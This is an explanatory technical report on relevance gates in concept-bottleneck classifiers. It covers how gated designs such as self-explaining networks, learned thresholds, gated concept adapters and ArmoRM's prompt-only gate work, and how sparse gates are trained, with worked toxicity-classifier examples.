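# Relevance gating in concept-bottleneck classifiers: learning how much each concept matters for a prediction

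## What is a concept-bottleneck classifier, and what does a relevance gate add?

A concept-bottleneck classifier is a machine-learning model that classifies inputs in two steps. It first scores the input on a list of named concepts, such as "black wings" for a photograph of a bird or "bone spur" for an x-ray of a knee. It then predicts the class from those scores alone. This design is meant to let a person inspect the named scores behind a prediction, whereas an ordinary neural network computes its prediction through thousands of internal numbers with no agreed meaning.

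A relevance gate, a later addition to this design, is a small learned component between the two steps. For each prediction, it scales down each concept's score or switches the concept off. The explanation can then list the few concepts whose gates are open instead of the whole vocabulary.

### From input to concepts to label

Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) named the design in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, though the idea is older. They cite systems from 2009 that recognised faces and animals using human-chosen attributes, but end-to-end neural networks soon became more accurate. In their method, the designer takes an end-to-end network, resizes one layer so that it has exactly one unit per concept, and adds a term to the training loss that penalises each unit for departing from the human label for its concept. Everything after that layer is the head, which gets all its information about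 the input from the concept scores.

Write c_j(x) for the score that the model assigns to concept j on input x. With a linear head, the raw class score, or logit, is

logit(x) = b + Σ_j w_j · c_j(x)

where w_j is a learned weight for concept j and b is a constant called the bias. For a yes-or-no label, the logistic function 1/(1 + e^(−logit)) turns the logit into a probability. Each product w_j · c_j(x) is that concept's contribution, and the contributions plus the bias add up exactly to the logit. This makes a linear head easy to explain, and it is the usual choice: Knab, Steinmann and colleagues (2026), in *What's in the Bottle?*, a survey of more than 100 works on concept bottlenecks, found linear heads to be by far the most popular kind. A head with hidden layers can capture combinations of concepts, but its output no longer splits into one term per concept.

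Koh and colleagues compared three ways of training the concept predictor and the head. In independent training, the head learns from the human concept labels, and the concept predictor is trained separately. In sequential training, the concept predictor is trained first, and the head then learns from its imperfect scores. Joint training fits both at once, with a setting λ that controls how much concept errors count relative to label errors.

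On 36,369 knee x-rays with ten clinical concepts, the joint model graded arthritis on a scale from 0 to 3 with a root-mean-square error of 0.418, lower than a standard network's 0.441. On CUB, a dataset of photographs of 200 bird species, the concepts were 112 visual attributes. The joint model misclassified 19.9% of the birds and the standard network 17.5%, while the other two schemes misclassified about 24%. Joint training probably did better than the other two because it can adjust the concept scores to help predict the label. The adjusted scores may then carry information beyond their concepts, a fault known as concept leakage.

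### Where the scores come from

In the original design, radiologists label the concepts in the knee images and annotators label those in the bird photos. Such labels are expensive and often noisy. Koh and colleagues cleaned the bird labels by majority vote within each species, so if more than half of the crows had black wings, every crow got the label "black wings". Even a crow photographed with its wings out of view gets the label, so a concept score trained on these labels partly measures the bird's species.

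Vision-language models can score concepts without hand-labelled examples of each one. CLIP, the best known, places images and text in one space, so the similarity between a picture and the phrase "black wings" can serve as the concept score. *From Neural Activations to Concepts* (Lee, Lanza and Wermter, 2023) describes the common method, which takes candidate concepts from a knowledge base, a dictionary or a language model, embeds each phrase with CLIP, and measures its cosine similarity to the embedded input. According to *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026), the label-free concept bottleneck model introduced by Oikarinen and colleagues in 2023 uses a language model to propose concepts, filters them, and then trains a new layer on top of a frozen image network to match CLIP's similarities. Any mistake in those similarities passes into the concept scores.

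For text, a language model can score the concepts. Labadie-Tamayo, Slijepčević and colleagues (2025), in *Distilling Knowledge from Large Language Models*, built a hate-speech classifier whose concepts are adjectives. They ask a language model whether each adjective describes the comment and use the probability that the reply begins with "yes" as the adjective's score.

### Correcting a concept by hand

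The head uses only the concept scores, so a person who spots a wrong score can overwrite it and recompute the prediction without retraining, which is called an intervention. In an example from Knab and colleagues, the model scores "bed" at 0.8 for a photograph of a living room. The user sets the score to 0.0, and the prediction changes to "living room".

Koh and colleagues simulated such a user by copying in the true concept values from the test data. On the knee x-rays, correcting just two of the ten concepts cut the error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. On the birds, they had to correct several groups of attributes before accuracy rose much. Intervention made predictions slightly worse on the x-rays when they set λ to 0.01, so that training heavily favoured the grade over the concepts. The head had learned to use scores that no longer matched the concepts they were named after. They also found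 corrections less effective with a linear head than with a small multi-layer one, and could not explain why.

An intervention only changes a number inside the model. A model can use a swelling score to predict the arthritis grade even if swelling accompanies arthritis without causing it. Setting that score to zero shows how the model uses swelling, but it isn't evidence that treating the swelling would help the knee. Knab and colleagues also found few systematic studies of real users.

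### Present, but not relevant

A concept score measures presence, or how strongly the concept seems to occur in the input. Even as a measure of presence, a low score is ambiguous. Knab and colleagues note that a value near zero can stand for weak evidence, positive evidence of absence, or not knowing. Relevance is how much the concept matters for this prediction, and a concept can be clearly present but completely irrelevant. For example, the comment "As a Muslim, I found this article helpful" mentions a religious identity, but that mention has no bearing on whether the comment is toxic.

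Toxicity classifiers make this mistake in practice. *Why Policy Prompts Are Not Enough* (2026) recounts earlier findings by Dixon, Borkan and their colleagues that classifiers more often flag harmless text as toxic when it contains words such as "gay", "Muslim" or "Jewish". Surana (2026), in *Fair and Calibrated Toxicity Detection with Robust Training and Abstention*, found the same fault in a small language model fine-tuned on Civil Comments, a public collection of reader comments. Overall, the model ranked a toxic comment above a harmless one 94% of the time. When the harmless comment mentioned Black people and the toxic one mentioned no identity group, the figure fell to 76%. This model had no concept layer, but adding a bottleneck would not by itself fix the fault, because the head can learn a positive weight for "identity mention" from the same data.

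A linear head's weights represent how relevant each concept is, but they are the same for every input. The identity mention in "as a Muslim, I found this helpful" should not affect the prediction, but in a comment that abuses Muslims, it may distinguish an attack on a group from a personal quarrel. A relevance gate takes a new value for each input, so the gate on the identity concept can be near 0 for the first comment and near 1 for the second.

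Gates are also used to shorten explanations. Designers often push most of a head's weights to zero so that each class depends on few concepts, but different classes use different concepts, so the model still uses nearly the whole vocabulary. In *Concept Bottleneck Models Without Predefined Concepts*, Schrodi, Schur and colleagues (2024) counted the concepts that contributed to classifying a single image from ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs. The label-free model used 4,238 of its 4,521 concepts on average. Their own gated model used 21 of 3,000 and reached 79.0% accuracy, compared with 79.6% for a version without either the gate or the concept dropout used alongside it. However, their gate cuts off low concept scores, which is closer to checking whether a concept is present than whether it is relevant.

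Another way to get a short list of concepts is to prune the vocabulary before fitting the final head, as *AnyBottle* (2026) does. The paper also mentions input-dependent gating as an alternative. Knab and colleagues found few systematic comparisons between making the concept scores sparse and making the head's weights sparse.

The term "relevance" can mislead because Labadie-Tamayo and colleagues use it for both the "relevance gate" in their hate-speech model and the adjective scores that enter it, which they call "relevance scores". Those scores measure how well an adjective describes the comment, which this report calls presence.

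### The gated formula, worked through

A gate g_j(x) multiplies the concept score before the head uses it:

logit(x) = b + Σ_j w_j · g_j(x) · c_j(x)

When every gate is 1, this is the ordinary linear head, and a gate of exactly 0 removes the concept's own term. If a gate had the same value for every input, w_j · g_j would be another fixed weight, so the gate must depend on the input for the head to compute anything an ordinary linear head can't. Designs differ in what information the gate receives and whether it can take values between 0 and 1.

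A toy classifier for toxic comments with four concepts (insult, profanity, identity mention and threat) illustrates the arithmetic. Suppose its bias is −1.5 and the comment is "Speaking as a Catholic, you are a bloody idiot".

| Concept | Score | Weight | Contribution without gate | Gate | Contribution with gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insult | 0.9 | 2.0 | 1.80 | 0.95 | 1.71 |
| Profanity | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.16 |
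| Identity mention | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.21 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| Threat | 0.1 | 3.0 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| Bias | | | −1.50 | | −1.50 |
| **Logit** | | | **1.21** | | **0.41** |
| **Probability of "toxic"** | | | **0.77** | | **0.60** |

Gating raises insult's share of the positive contributions from about two thirds to nearly nine tenths. An explanation that drops everything below 0.1 would now read "insult, and some profanity", which is roughly what a human moderator would say.

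Threat and identity mention both contribute almost nothing, but for different reasons. The comment contains hardly any threat, whereas identity mention scores 0.7 but the gate suppresses it. Showing only the final contributions would hide this difference, which is a reason to print the score and the gate side by side.

The gates also changed the prediction. The logit fell by 0.80, and threat (0.27) and profanity (0.24) each contributed more to the fall than the identity mention (0.20). A gate of this kind is part of the classifier's computation, unlike highlighting added to the explanation afterwards. The toy example keeps the weights fixed to make the effect visible. In a real system that trains gates and weights together, the weights can shift to compensate.

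Gating also changes how much an intervention affects the prediction. Suppose the classifier has missed a veiled threat, and a moderator raises the threat score from 0.1 to 1.0. Without gates, the probability rises from 0.77 to 0.98. If the threat gate stays at 0.10, the probability rises only from 0.60 to 0.66. The correction takes full effect only if the gate opens in response, which depends on whether the model recomputes the gate from the corrected scores.

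Ranjbar, Momtazi and Homayounpoor (2026), in *Gated Concept Adapters*, applied almost the same formula to a real toxicity model. They froze a trained concept-based classifier and learned only one multiplier for each pair of concept and label, plus a small adjustment to the bias. Among other things, the training objective rewarded keeping the toxicity logit stable when one identity term replaced another. The average shift under such swaps fell by roughly half, from 0.45 to 0.24. The F1 score on the main toxicity label, which accounts for both missed cases and false alarms, fell slightly, from 0.708 to 0.698. The multipliers are the same for every comment, so they reweight the concepts without adapting to individual comments.

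### What the short list is worth

A plausible list of concepts may not show how a model made its prediction. In *When Do Language-Grounded Explanations Help?*, Noor and Gutiérrez Gaitán (2026) built a model that grades pain in sheep from their faces and also receives clinical descriptions of the ears, eyes and nose through a learned gate. The gate stayed open and the attention maps looked sensible, but deleting a whole description changed the logit by only about 0.0001. The model was relying on the sheep's appearance through another path. They then closed that path with a strict concept bottleneck, which forced every prediction to go through the named concepts. When they trained this model without concept labels, its agreement with the true pain grades did not change, but its concept accuracy fell from 0.801 to 0.109, so the concepts it used no longer matched their names.

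The toy classifier's answer of "insult, and some profanity" is shorter than the full list of four concepts, but it may not be a more accurate account of how the model arrived at 0.60. It can also leave out a concept that affected the prediction. If the model has learned to score "insult" a little higher whenever a comment mentions a religion, the identity mention still pushes the prediction towards "toxic", even though its own gate is almost closed.

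## What can a gate read, and what can it output?

Some input-dependent gates compute their value from only the score of the concept they control, while others use the whole input, such as a photograph or comment. If a gate reads the same information for two inputs, it gives them the same value, so a gate that reads more can distinguish more inputs. But it can also use information that no named concept contains, in which case the list of concepts omits part of the reason for the prediction.

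The comments "Speaking as a Catholic, you are a bloody idiot" and "You are a bloody Catholic idiot" both contain an insult, a swear word and a religious identity, so a model could easily give them the same concept scores. But the identity is part of the attack only in the second comment. If the scores are the same, a gate that reads only the scores has to treat the two comments alike, so a gate must read the text itself to tell them apart.

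### Coefficients computed from the whole input

The gated formula goes back to self-explaining neural networks. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks*, started from ordinary linear regression, which multiplies each measurement by a fixed coefficient and adds up the results. They replaced the raw measurements with concept scores and let the coefficients depend on the input:

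f(x) = Σ_j θ_j(x) · h_j(x)

Here h_j(x) is the concept score, written c_j(x) elsewhere, and the coefficient θ_j(x) takes the place of the weight times the gate, w_j · g_j(x). A neural network computes θ from the whole input. The coefficients have no fixed range and can be negative, so a concept that counts towards a class in one image can count against it in another. With ten classes, the network outputs ten coefficients for every concept.

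Most of the model's capacity is in θ. For CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, the concept encoder had two convolutional layers and the coefficient network had five much wider ones. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola warned that without further constraints, such a model is "surely no more interpretable than" any deep network. In an extreme case, one concept scores 1 for every image. Multiplying by 1 changes nothing, so θ can do all the classifying by itself. The explanation will still show the concept as present with a large coefficient, even though its score carries no information about the image.

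Their remedy was to make the coefficients change slowly. Near any input x₀, they wanted

‖θ(x) − θ(x₀)‖ ≤ L · ‖h(x) − h(x₀)‖

for some constant L, which means that the coefficients may move only in step with the concepts. This condition is hard to impose directly, so they added a penalty to the training loss:

‖∇f(x) − θ(x)ᵀ J_h(x)‖

The first term, ∇f(x), describes how the output responds to small changes in the input. In the second term, the matrix J_h(x) describes how the concept scores respond to the same changes. The two terms would be equal if the coefficients were constant. By the product rule, they differ by Σ_j h_j(x) · ∇θ_j(x), the part of the output's response that comes from changes in the coefficients rather than in the concept scores.

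The penalty reduced accuracy only slightly in their tests. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, accuracy was 99.11% without it and 98.7% at the strongest setting they tried. On COMPAS, a dataset about the risk of criminal reoffending, they compared explanations for two people whose records differed only in race, and the explanations were more similar when they trained the model with the penalty. However, the condition applies only near each input, so two inputs that are far apart can have the same concept scores and still get very different coefficients.

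### A threshold on the concept's own score

Schrodi and colleagues built a gate that reads almost nothing. Their concepts come from an existing image classifier: an algorithm breaks the network's internal activations down into recurring patterns, and a concept's score is the cosine similarity between the image's activations and one pattern. These similarities are hardly ever exactly zero, so without a gate nearly every concept has a small effect on every classification. The gate subtracts a learned offset o_j from the score and cuts off anything below zero:

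gated score = max(0, c_j(x) − o_j)

For positive scores, this is the same as multiplying the score by g_j(x) = max(0, 1 − o_j / c_j(x)). With an offset of 0.2, a score of 0.15 becomes 0, a score of 0.25 becomes 0.05 (a multiplier of 0.2), and a score of 0.6 becomes 0.4 (a multiplier of 0.67). The gate sets the scores of weak concepts to 0 and also shrinks those of strong ones. Each concept needs its own offset because scores are distributed differently from concept to concept. Some concepts have one cluster of scores for "present" and another for "absent", while others have scores spread evenly over the range.

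Training fits only the offsets and the head, and leaves the concept scores frozen. The loss adds a penalty on the gated scores to the usual penalty on the head's weights, which limits how many concepts stay open for each image. Setting all of a concept's weights in the head to zero would also remove it, but for every image, and accuracy falls as the vocabulary shrinks.

The figure of 21 open concepts per ImageNet image comes from the 2024 preprint by Schrodi, Schur and colleagues. The original network, with no concept layer, reached 80.9% accuracy. The journal version, *Selective Concept Bottleneck Models Without Predefined Concepts* (2025), revised the count and added two other gates. JumpReLU leaves a score unchanged if it exceeds the offset and otherwise replaces it with zero, which makes it a hard gate. Top-k subtracts the offsets and keeps the k highest results.

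| Gate (ImageNet) | Concepts open per image, of 3,000 | Accuracy | Concepts needed to explain 95% of the prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3,000 | 79.80% | 8.79 |
| Subtract and cut off (the original gate) | 47.8 | 79.07% | 3.83 |
| JumpReLU | 42.8 | 79.49% | 5.05 |
| Top-k | 42.0 | 79.32% | 4.95 |

In the journal version, the original gate leaves 47.8 concepts open, more than twice the preprint's figure, at almost the same accuracy. The journal version counts a concept if its gated score is above zero and it has a non-zero weight for at least one class. By that count, gating lowers accuracy by 0.3 to 0.7 percentage points.

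The gate reduces the number of open concepts from 3,000 to about 45, but most of the concepts it removes had little effect on the predicted class. The last column shows how many concepts together make up 95% of the absolute contributions to that class. Without a gate, fewer than nine were enough on average, so the gate shortens the list of main contributions by only four or five entries. The gate was much less selective on the CUB bird photographs, where it left 61 of 200 concepts open.

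A gate that reads only its own concept's score is easy to audit, because nothing else in the input can change it and one number per concept determines its behaviour. It also responds well to corrections. If the threat concept has a weight of 3.0 and an offset of 0.2, and a moderator raises its score from 0.1 to 1.0, its contribution rises from 0 to 2.4 and no other contribution changes. But the gate responds only to a concept's presence, so if "identity mention" has the same score in a friendly comment and an abusive one, its gate is the same in both.

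Top-k is a partial exception because it keeps only the k highest-scoring concepts open, so a concept can drop out when another scores higher. Schrodi and colleagues preferred it partly because k directly sets the length of the list, whereas with the other two gates the length also depends on the weight penalty and the dropout rate.

### A gate that reads all the concept scores

A gate can respond to context using only the named concepts if it reads all their scores. The gated concept adapters of Ranjbar and colleagues work this way. They attach to a Transformer, the standard kind of language model, which splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a vector called a hidden state for each token at each layer.

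At every selected layer, a small network squeezes each token's hidden state into a few numbers and expands those into raw concept scores. There are 56 scores per layer in the emotion classifier and 40 in the toxicity classifier. Nobody labels these concepts in advance. Language models propose names for them after training, based on the phrases that activate them most. The gates for token t are

g_t = σ((W c_t + b) / τ)

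where c_t is the list of raw scores for that token, σ is the logistic function, b is a list of biases and τ is a setting called the temperature. W is a square matrix with one row and one column per concept, which comes to 3,136 weights per layer in the emotion model. The entries on its diagonal let a concept affect its own gate, and all the others let concepts affect each other's.

Suppose, for example, that the gate on "identity mention" has a bias of −3 and a weight of 4 on one of those other entries, the insult score. In "As a Muslim, I found this article helpful", the insult score is 0.05, so the sum is −2.8 and the gate is 0.06. In a comment with an insult score of 0.9, the sum is 0.6 and the gate is 0.65. Identity therefore counts more when there is also an insult, an effect that a threshold on the identity score could not produce. With a temperature of 0.5 instead of 1, the two gate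 values become 0.004 and 0.77. Lower temperatures push gates towards 0 or 1, but a logistic gate never reaches either exactly, and Ranjbar and colleagues used only soft gates.

The same gate would open for "Speaking as a Catholic, you are a bloody idiot", where the identity is incidental, because the insult score is high there too. The four scores don't record whom the insult is aimed at. To fix this, a designer could add a concept such as "insult directed at a group" or let the gate read something other than the scores.

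In practice, a user of this model can't look up "the gate on insult" as a single number. The toxicity model accepts up to 256 tokens, so one comment can produce 10,240 gate values per layer. The model combines the gated scores in two steps. It takes a weighted average over the tokens, and then another over the layers, with separate layer weights for each label. The contribution of concept j at layer ℓ to label k is

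a_kℓ · w_kj · Σ_t α_t · g_tj · c_tj

where α_t is the weight of token t at that layer, a_kℓ is the weight of layer ℓ for label k, and w_kj is the head's weight. Ranjbar and colleagues rank concepts by this whole product and not by their gates. But the model computes both sets of averaging weights from the gated scores, so they act as further input-dependent multipliers. A concept can draw weight towards one token or layer and so change the contributions of other concepts. The ranking treats those weights as fixed and leaves this effect out.

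In a second experiment, the language model Qwen fills in a missing verb. For computational stability, the gate in this experiment reads the token's hidden state directly instead of the raw concept scores. The formula looks almost the same, with the hidden state in place of c_t. But a hidden state contains whatever the language model has computed about the token and its context, so this gate can respond to things that none of the 64 concepts at its layer represents.

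### A gate that reads only the prompt

A gate can also read one part of the input while helping to score another. The clearest examples are reward models, which score a chatbot's responses in place of human judges so that developers can train the chatbot to score higher. Some reward models have the same structure as a concept bottleneck, with named scores combined in a weighted sum, though they are not usually called that.

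In *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*, Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) built a reward model called ArmoRM. A language model reads the prompt and response together, and a linear layer turns its final hidden state into 19 ratings, including helpfulness, correctness and verbosity. A separate gating network reads only the hidden state at the end of the prompt. It outputs 19 positive weights that add up to one, and the reward is the weighted sum of the ratings. They reasoned that safety should count heavily for a prompt that could easily draw out a harmful response, and much less for a maths problem. They fitted the ratings first, froze them, and then trained only the gate and one scaling constant on pairs of responses labelled with the preferred one.

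The choice of input has a useful consequence. Two responses to the same prompt get the same weights, so the difference between their rewards is

R(A) − R(B) = Σ_j g_j(prompt) · (r_j(A) − r_j(B))

where r_j is the rating on attribute j. The gate has no information about either response, so it can't favour A over B except by deciding which ratings count. Any difference between the two rewards has to come from the ratings themselves. The drawback is that the gate can't react to a surprise. If a response to a harmless maths question contains dangerous instructions, the safety rating may drop sharply, but its weight remains the one that the gate chose for a maths question.

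Because the weights add up to one, their values also mean something different from those of the gates above. With 19 attributes, the average weight is about 0.05, so a weight of 0.1 is about twice the average, whereas a logistic gate of 0.1 is nearly closed. One weight can rise only if others fall, so a low weight may mean only that other attributes mattered more.

Most of the ratings rose with the length of the response, so a weighted sum of them with positive weights would favour long responses too. Wang and colleagues therefore subtracted a multiple of the verbosity rating from each of the others, choosing each multiple so that the adjusted rating no longer correlated with verbosity on a reference dataset. A gate that can output negative values, like θ in a self-explaining network, could in principle have learned this subtraction.

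On RewardBench, a test of how often reward models pick the better of two responses, ArmoRM scored 89.0, compared with 83.6 for the conventional reward model that supplied its backbone. The two models differ in both ratings and gating, so their scores don't show how much the gate contributed. *Quantile Regression for Distributional Reward Models in RLHF* (Dorka, 2024) kept the prompt-only gate but replaced each rating with a range of estimates from pessimistic to optimistic. The gate then averages distributions instead of single numbers, and a developer can see when a response is likely to divide opinion.

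Input-dependent weights also make a model harder to summarise. *reward-lens* (2026) presents a software library for inspecting reward models and uses ArmoRM as a stress test. Many of the library's analyses look for a single direction in the hidden state along which the reward increases. ArmoRM has no such direction, because its weights change with every prompt. For overall analyses, the library averages the directions of the 19 ratings, which gives every attribute the same weight and ignores the gate. For finer analyses, it keeps the 19 directions separate.

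### Fixed gates and a choice of heads

A global gate, which has one value for the whole dataset, doesn't have this difficulty. Ranjbar and colleagues added global multipliers to their finished toxicity model to make it less sensitive to identity terms. They started the multipliers near 1 and penalised large departures from that value.

A gate that reads nothing turns down the same concepts for every comment, and the results show the limits of this. When a harmless comment mentioned an identity group and a toxic one did not, the model's chance of ranking the two correctly rose from 0.905 to 0.934. When only the toxic comment mentioned the group, the chance fell from 0.970 to 0.951. As one would expect, the model mistakes fewer harmless comments for toxic ones when people mention their religion, but it also becomes slightly worse at recognising attacks that mention a religion.

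A model can choose from a few complete heads, a middle option between using one fixed set of weights and computing a new set for every input. *Mixture of Concept Bottleneck Experts* (De Santis, Ciravegna and colleagues, 2026) tested models with one to five heads. A selector network assigns each head a probability based on the input, and at test time the model samples one head from those probabilities and uses only that head. In the simplest version, every head is linear, with its own weights and bias. If a concept has a weight of 2 in one head and 0 in another, choosing between them in effect gates that concept, but the model can't gate it independently of the other concepts.

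One of their datasets makes the selector's role easy to see. Each image shows two handwritten digits with an arithmetic sign between them, and the task is to give the result. The concepts are the two digits. For an 8 and a 2, the correct result is 10, 6, 16 or 4, depending on the sign, and no concept records the sign. A linear head with weights 1 and 1 adds the digits, and one with weights 1 and −1 subtracts them, but the selector has to find out from the image which head to use. The resulting explanation, "8 minus 2", is correct and complete as arithmetic. It just doesn't include the reason for subtracting. (Linear heads can't multiply, so a second version of the model searches for formulas with other operations.)

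Extra heads helped most when the relation between concepts and label varied from input to input, as here, or when De Santis and colleagues removed some concepts from the vocabulary. In the second case, some of the gain probably came from information about the missing concepts that reached the prediction through the selector. They acknowledge that the selector is a black box, but its choice among five heads can add at most about 2.3 bits of information to what the concept scores contain.

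A model that computes new weights for every input has no such limit. De Santis and colleagues compared their model with LICEM, a concept model of this type. For the concept "brown underparts" and the bird species crested auklet, LICEM's weights spread continuously around zero, while a model with two heads could use only two values, both of which a person could check in advance. When the researchers mixed each input with an equal amount of random noise, LICEM made very large errors. Replacing all its concept scores with the true values did not restore its accuracy; the weights still came from the noisy input.

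### The designs side by side

The last column of the table shows whether overwriting one concept's score by hand can change the gate on another concept. A gate that reads the input and not the scores doesn't change when someone overwrites a score, even the score of its own concept. Some designs not in the table read the embedding of a whole image and output exactly 0 or 1.

| Design | What the gate reads | Output | Exact zero? | Can one concept's score move another's gate? |
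|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-explaining network | The whole input | Any number, including negative ones | Not by design | No |
| Learned offset (Schrodi and colleagues) | Its own concept's score | Multiplier from 0 to 1 | Yes | No |
| JumpReLU | Its own concept's score | 0 or 1 | Yes | No |
| Top-k | The ranking of all scores | Multiplier from 0 to 1, at most k concepts open | Yes | Yes, by taking its place |
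| Gated concept adapter | All concept scores of one token at one layer | Between 0 and 1 | No | Yes |
| Gated concept adapter, Qwen version | The token's hidden state | Between 0 and 1 | No | No |
| ArmoRM | The prompt, without the response | 19 positive weights that add up to 1 | No | No |
| Global gate | Nothing | One fixed number per concept, or per concept and label | Possible | No |
| Choice of linear heads (De Santis and colleagues) | The whole input | One of a few fixed sets of weights | Yes, for single weights | No |

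## How does a gate learn to switch concepts off?

Training adjusts the weights of an input-dependent gate together with those of the head, usually to reduce the label loss, which measures how wrong the class predictions are. This can close the gate on a concept that causes errors, but it has little effect on the gate for a concept that doesn't change the prediction. In a vocabulary of thousands, most concepts barely affect the prediction for any single image. Designers who want only a few concepts to stay active therefore add a second term to the loss that penalizes open gates.

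### Why harmless concepts stay open

Suppose a soft gate is g = σ(a), where σ is the logistic function and a is a number that the model computes from the input. For a yes-or-no label, the gradient of the label loss with respect to a is

(p − y) · w · c · g · (1 − g)

where p is the predicted probability, y is the true label (0 or 1), w is the concept's weight and c is its score. Training moves a in the opposite direction to this gradient. If the concept pushes predictions the right way about as often as the wrong way, the terms roughly cancel over the dataset and the gate stays near its starting value. That value is usually about 0.5, because a usually starts near 0.

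A concept that has the same effect on every input also makes no difference to the label loss once the bias adjusts for it. If a concept scores 0.5 on every comment, with a weight of 0.4 and a gate of 0.5, it adds 0.1 to every logit. Lowering the bias by 0.1 then gives the same predictions as closing the gate would.

The gate in the sheep-pain model of Noor and Gutiérrez Gaitán stayed open for much the same reason. It controls how much of the clinical text enters the model's representation of each part of the face:

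representation = appearance + gate · text vector

This gate scales a vector added to the appearance features and not a concept score, but the training problem is the same. Noor and Gutiérrez Gaitán reasoned that training would drive the gate towards 0 if the text was not useful, so the gate's value would measure how much the model relied on the text. On the test images, the gate averaged 0.411, with many values near 0.5, even though deleting a description had almost no effect on the prediction.

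The text vector turned out to be nearly constant. Each part of the face has four clinical phrases, and the vector is a weighted average of their embeddings. The model gave every phrase a weight of about 0.25 whatever the image showed, so each sheep's ears received almost the same vector. Later layers can compensate for a constant vector, just as a bias can for a constant contribution, so an open gate cost nothing. Removing the text pathway altogether raised agreement with the true pain grades from 0.578 to 0.595 on Cohen's kappa, a scale on which 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. (The paper's text reports a loss of 0.010 instead. Either way, the change is smaller than the variation between test folds.)

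### Why an on/off switch has no gradient

A hard gate might output 1 when a is above 0 and 0 otherwise. Gradient descent, the standard training method, depends on how the loss changes when a moves slightly. Moving a from 0.30 to 0.31 leaves the gate at 1, so the loss stays the same and the gradient is 0. The gradient is 0 everywhere except at the jump, where it doesn't exist, so training gets no information about which gates to flip. Trying every combination is also infeasible, because the 312 attributes of the CUB bird photographs allow about 10^94 on/off patterns for each image.

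Louizos, Welling and Kingma (2017), in *Learning Sparse Neural Networks through L0 Regularization*, faced this problem in pruning neural networks during training and considered several existing workarounds. REINFORCE draws random on/off patterns and makes the successful ones more likely, but its gradient estimates are very noisy. The straight-through estimator uses the hard gate for the prediction but ignores the step when computing the gradient, which biases the gradient. The concrete distribution replaces the switch with a random number between 0 and 1 that usually falls close to one end. This gives a usable gradient, but the number is never exactly 0.

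### A charge on the size of each gate

The simplest remedy keeps the soft gate and charges for its value:

loss = cross-entropy + λ · Σ_j g_j(x)

The label loss is usually cross-entropy, and λ sets how strongly the gate penalty counts. The penalty is L1, the sum of absolute values, which is just the sum of the gates because they are never negative. In *Clarity*, Panousis and Marcos (2026) trained concept gates this way on photographs of birds and scenes, computing each gate from the image's CLIP embedding.

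L1 penalties are more often applied to the head's weights, but applying one to the gates can switch a concept off for one photograph and leave it on for the next.

The L1 penalty's gradient with respect to a is λ · g · (1 − g), which shrinks as the gate approaches zero. At g = 0.01, it is about 25 times smaller than at g = 0.5. The gate also never reaches exactly zero, so the designer has to choose a cut-off below which a concept counts as switched off.

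The penalty can also fall without any concept becoming less important. If training divides every gate by ten and multiplies every weight by ten, the predictions stay the same but the penalty falls by 90%. An additional penalty on the weights, like the one Schrodi and colleagues use, limits this.

### A charge on whether the gate is open

The L0 norm of a list is the number of entries that aren't zero. It is the natural measure of an explanation's length, and a gate of 0.2 costs as much as a gate of 1. But a count has the same flat steps as a hard gate. Louizos and colleagues made it trainable by adding noise to the gate and charging for the probability that it is open. They call the result a hard concrete gate. It works in three steps:

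1. Sample: draw a random number u between 0 and 1 and compute s = σ((log u − log(1 − u) + a) / τ), where τ is the temperature.
2. Stretch: compute 1.2 · s − 0.1, which widens the range from (0, 1) to (−0.1, 1.1).
3. Clip: replace anything below 0 with 0 and anything above 1 with 1.

Suppose a = −2 and τ = 2/3. If u is 0.3, then s is 0.014, the stretched value is −0.083 and the gate is exactly 0. If u is 0.9, then s is 0.573 and the gate is 0.59. Over many draws, this gate is open about 40% of the time. The general formula for this probability is σ(a + 2.4τ), a smooth function of a, so the loss

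cross-entropy + λ · Σ_j σ(a_j + 2.4τ)

has an ordinary gradient. The noise also largely closes the loophole in the L1 penalty. To lower the charge, the gate has to be exactly 0 in more of the draws, and in those draws even a very large weight can't bring the concept back.

At test time, the model stretches and clips σ(a) directly, without the noise or temperature, so the gate is exactly 0 whenever a is below about −2.4. During training at a temperature of 2/3, however, a gate with a = −2.4 was still open in 31% of draws, so the head learned its weights with a concept that is missing from the final model.

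Louizos and colleagues gave each neuron one gate for the whole dataset. *Sparse-by-Design Cross-Modality Prediction* (2026) notes that the same construction also supports gates that depend on the input. Panousis and Marcos use such gates, computing a from the image embedding.

### Drawing gates from a sparse prior

A Bernoulli gate is a weighted coin toss: it is 1 with probability π and 0 otherwise. Panousis, Ienco and Marcos (2023), in *Sparse Linear Concept Discovery Models*, used such gates in what they call a Concept Discovery Model. CLIP supplies the concept scores, a linear head predicts the class, and a separate linear map reads the image embedding E(x) to set the probability for each concept:

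π_j(x) = σ(v_j · E(x))

Here v_j is a list of learned weights for concept j. The linear map takes less memory than storing a separate gate for every training image, and it also produces gates for new images.

The extra term in the loss measures how far each probability is from a fixed target α, called the prior. Panousis and colleagues set α to 0.0001, which expresses the assumption that almost every concept is off. The measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

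D(π, α) = π · log(π/α) + (1 − π) · log((1 − π)/(1 − α))

and training minimises

cross-entropy + β · Σ_j D(π_j(x), α)

with β also set to 0.0001. The paper prints a minus sign before the second term. That sign belongs to the equivalent problem of maximising the log-likelihood minus the divergence. In a loss to be minimised, it would reward gates for moving away from the prior.

With natural logarithms, the divergence is in nats, the same unit as the cross-entropy. The table compares the divergence with the other two penalties before they are multiplied by λ or β.

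| σ(a) | L1 | Hard concrete, τ = 2/3 | Bernoulli, prior 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.83 | 3.9 |
| 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.98 | 8.0 |

Despite its Bayesian derivation, the Bernoulli penalty is close to an L1 penalty on the probabilities. For a prior this small, the divergence is almost exactly 9.2 · π minus a correction of at most 0.7, where 9.2 is the logarithm of 1/α. Raising the prior to 0.01 would only halve that factor to 4.6, whereas halving β halves the whole penalty. The main difference from L1 gating is that during training the gate acts like a random on/off switch instead of scaling each concept continuously.

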